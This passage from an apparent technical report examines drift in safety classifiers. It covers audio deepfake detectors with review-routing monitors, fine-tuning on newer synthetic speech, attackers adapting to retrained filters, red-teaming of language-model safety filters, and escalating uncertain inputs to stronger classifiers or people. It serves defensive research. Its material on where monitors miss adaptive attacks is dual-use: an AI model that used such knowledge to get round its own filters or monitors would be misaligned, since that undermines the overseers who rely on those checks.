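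If a recording is close to only one reference, the system accepts the detector's decision. If it is close to both or neither, the system sends it to review. The table shows results in percent for one type of detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5, both public benchmarks. In-the-Wild is a more realistic collection. The last column shows the expected result of sending the same share of recordings to review at random.

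| Training data | Test data | Sent to review | Fakes accepted without monitor | Fakes accepted with monitor | With random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0 | 5.49 | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 81.1 | 17.29 | 0.00 | 3.3 |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 95.1 | 54.08 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 79.5 | 61.72 | 0.02 | 12.7 |

The monitor clearly does better than random review, but only the first row has a workload most organisations could handle. With another type of detector, the monitor sent 99.7 percent of the ASVspoof 2019 recordings to review. The share of accepted fakes fell from 59.43 to 0.15 percent, about what random review would achieve.

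The high starting rates are also largely due to a fixed threshold of 0.5. On ASVspoof 5, the detector in the second row had an equal error rate of 4.36 percent, so a better threshold alone would have cut accepted fakes from 17.29 to 4.36 percent. However, finding that threshold requires labelled recordings.

Prokeš and colleagues found that drift in genuine recordings caused part of the high alert rate on ASVspoof 5, presumably because the benchmark includes many audio codecs and recording conditions. Some genuine recordings fell in the region of familiar fakes. When the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 processed ASVspoof 5, it made wrong decisions that the monitor marked as trustworthy on 3.42 percent of all recordings. Nearly all of these were genuine recordings that the detector rejected. Adding only new fakes to the training set would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

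### Do past gaps predict future ones?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether new training data reduces errors. They fine-tuned their largest detector on real speech and an equal amount of fake speech chosen randomly from one version of MLAAD, a synthetic speech collection that adds new generators with each version. The table shows equal error rates in percent after fine-tuning on eight hours of fake speech.

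| Fine-tuning data | Version 6 test | Version 7 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 6.42 |
| Version 2 | 2.65 | 3.99 |
| Version 5 | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Version 6 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Version 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

The fall in error rate from 6.42 to 0.57 percent is the most impressive result, but the fine-tuning and test recordings came from the same generators. The same is true when a detector fine-tuned on version 6 data is tested on version 6. In practice, a team has to detect fakes newer than the ones it has for training, so a more realistic test is to fine-tune on version 6 data and test on version 7, where the error rate fell to 1.52 percent. Fine-tuning on older data helped much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that versions 6 and 7 may use similar techniques, such as diffusion.

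The real speech for fine-tuning and testing came from the same collection, so some of the improvement may have come from the detector getting better at recognising those genuine recordings rather than at detecting new fakes. That would explain why fine-tuning on version 2 data reduced errors on version 7 without reducing the measured drift.

The amount of data also mattered. Half an hour of version 7 fakes lowered the error rate on that version only to 6.35 percent, while two hours lowered it to 5.36 percent and four hours to 2.23 percent. But every run made five passes over its data, so the smaller sets probably also gave the detector fewer updates. More passes over the half-hour set might have lowered the error rate further.

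Speech generators change even when nobody is trying to fool a particular detector, but people who want to get past a filter may change their methods in response to its retraining. Suppose 80 percent of misuse is of type A and 20 percent is of type B, and a filter misses half of each. Retraining with new samples lowers the miss rate on A to 10 percent. If nothing else changes, the overall miss rate falls from 50 to 18 percent. If half of the people using A switch to B, it falls only to 34 percent. On a test set collected before the retraining, the miss rate would still be 18 percent, because that set has the original mix of A and B.

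Tests with recorded attacks can be too optimistic because the attacker has had no chance to adapt to the monitor being tested. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against their language model. The share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, but the attacker had received no feedback from the monitor.

Many developers search for weaknesses themselves, a practice called red-teaming. Lenin and colleagues do this every week. Alfano and colleagues use an automated red-teamer to produce training transcripts, which lets them fill some gaps before real users find them. The solution may also be to redesign the filter rather than add samples. After testers found new weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier filter, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with one that judges each response together with its request. Testers found 13 serious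 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but if both were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about a quarter of the time.

### Escalating unfamiliar inputs while new data arrives

Collecting and labelling samples takes time. In the meantime, a filter can send difficult inputs to a stronger classifier or a person. In one of Anthropic's systems, a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. Kramár and colleagues send a request to a language model only when a probe's score falls between two thresholds. Escalating about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using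 the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Sending inputs to a second classifier based on the first one's score misses the first classifier's confident mistakes. Measuring an input's distance from the training data, as Prokeš and colleagues do, can still identify those inputs as unfamiliar. The second classifier also has to be good at the inputs it receives. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4 percent of the attacks in long requests, so escalating those requests to it would help little.

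Rejecting unfamiliar inputs outright protects better against misuse but is much harder on ordinary users. People who speak a poorly covered language or have an unusual microphone would be refused most often, although most of them mean no harm. Rejection may suit a bank that verifies customers by voice and can ask for another form of identification. Escalation is usually better for a general assistant.

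Reviewers' decisions on escalated inputs also provide labels for the regions where the filter lacks them. But these inputs are a selective sample, like the wake-word logs described earlier, so the team should also label a small random share of the inputs that the filter handles on its own.
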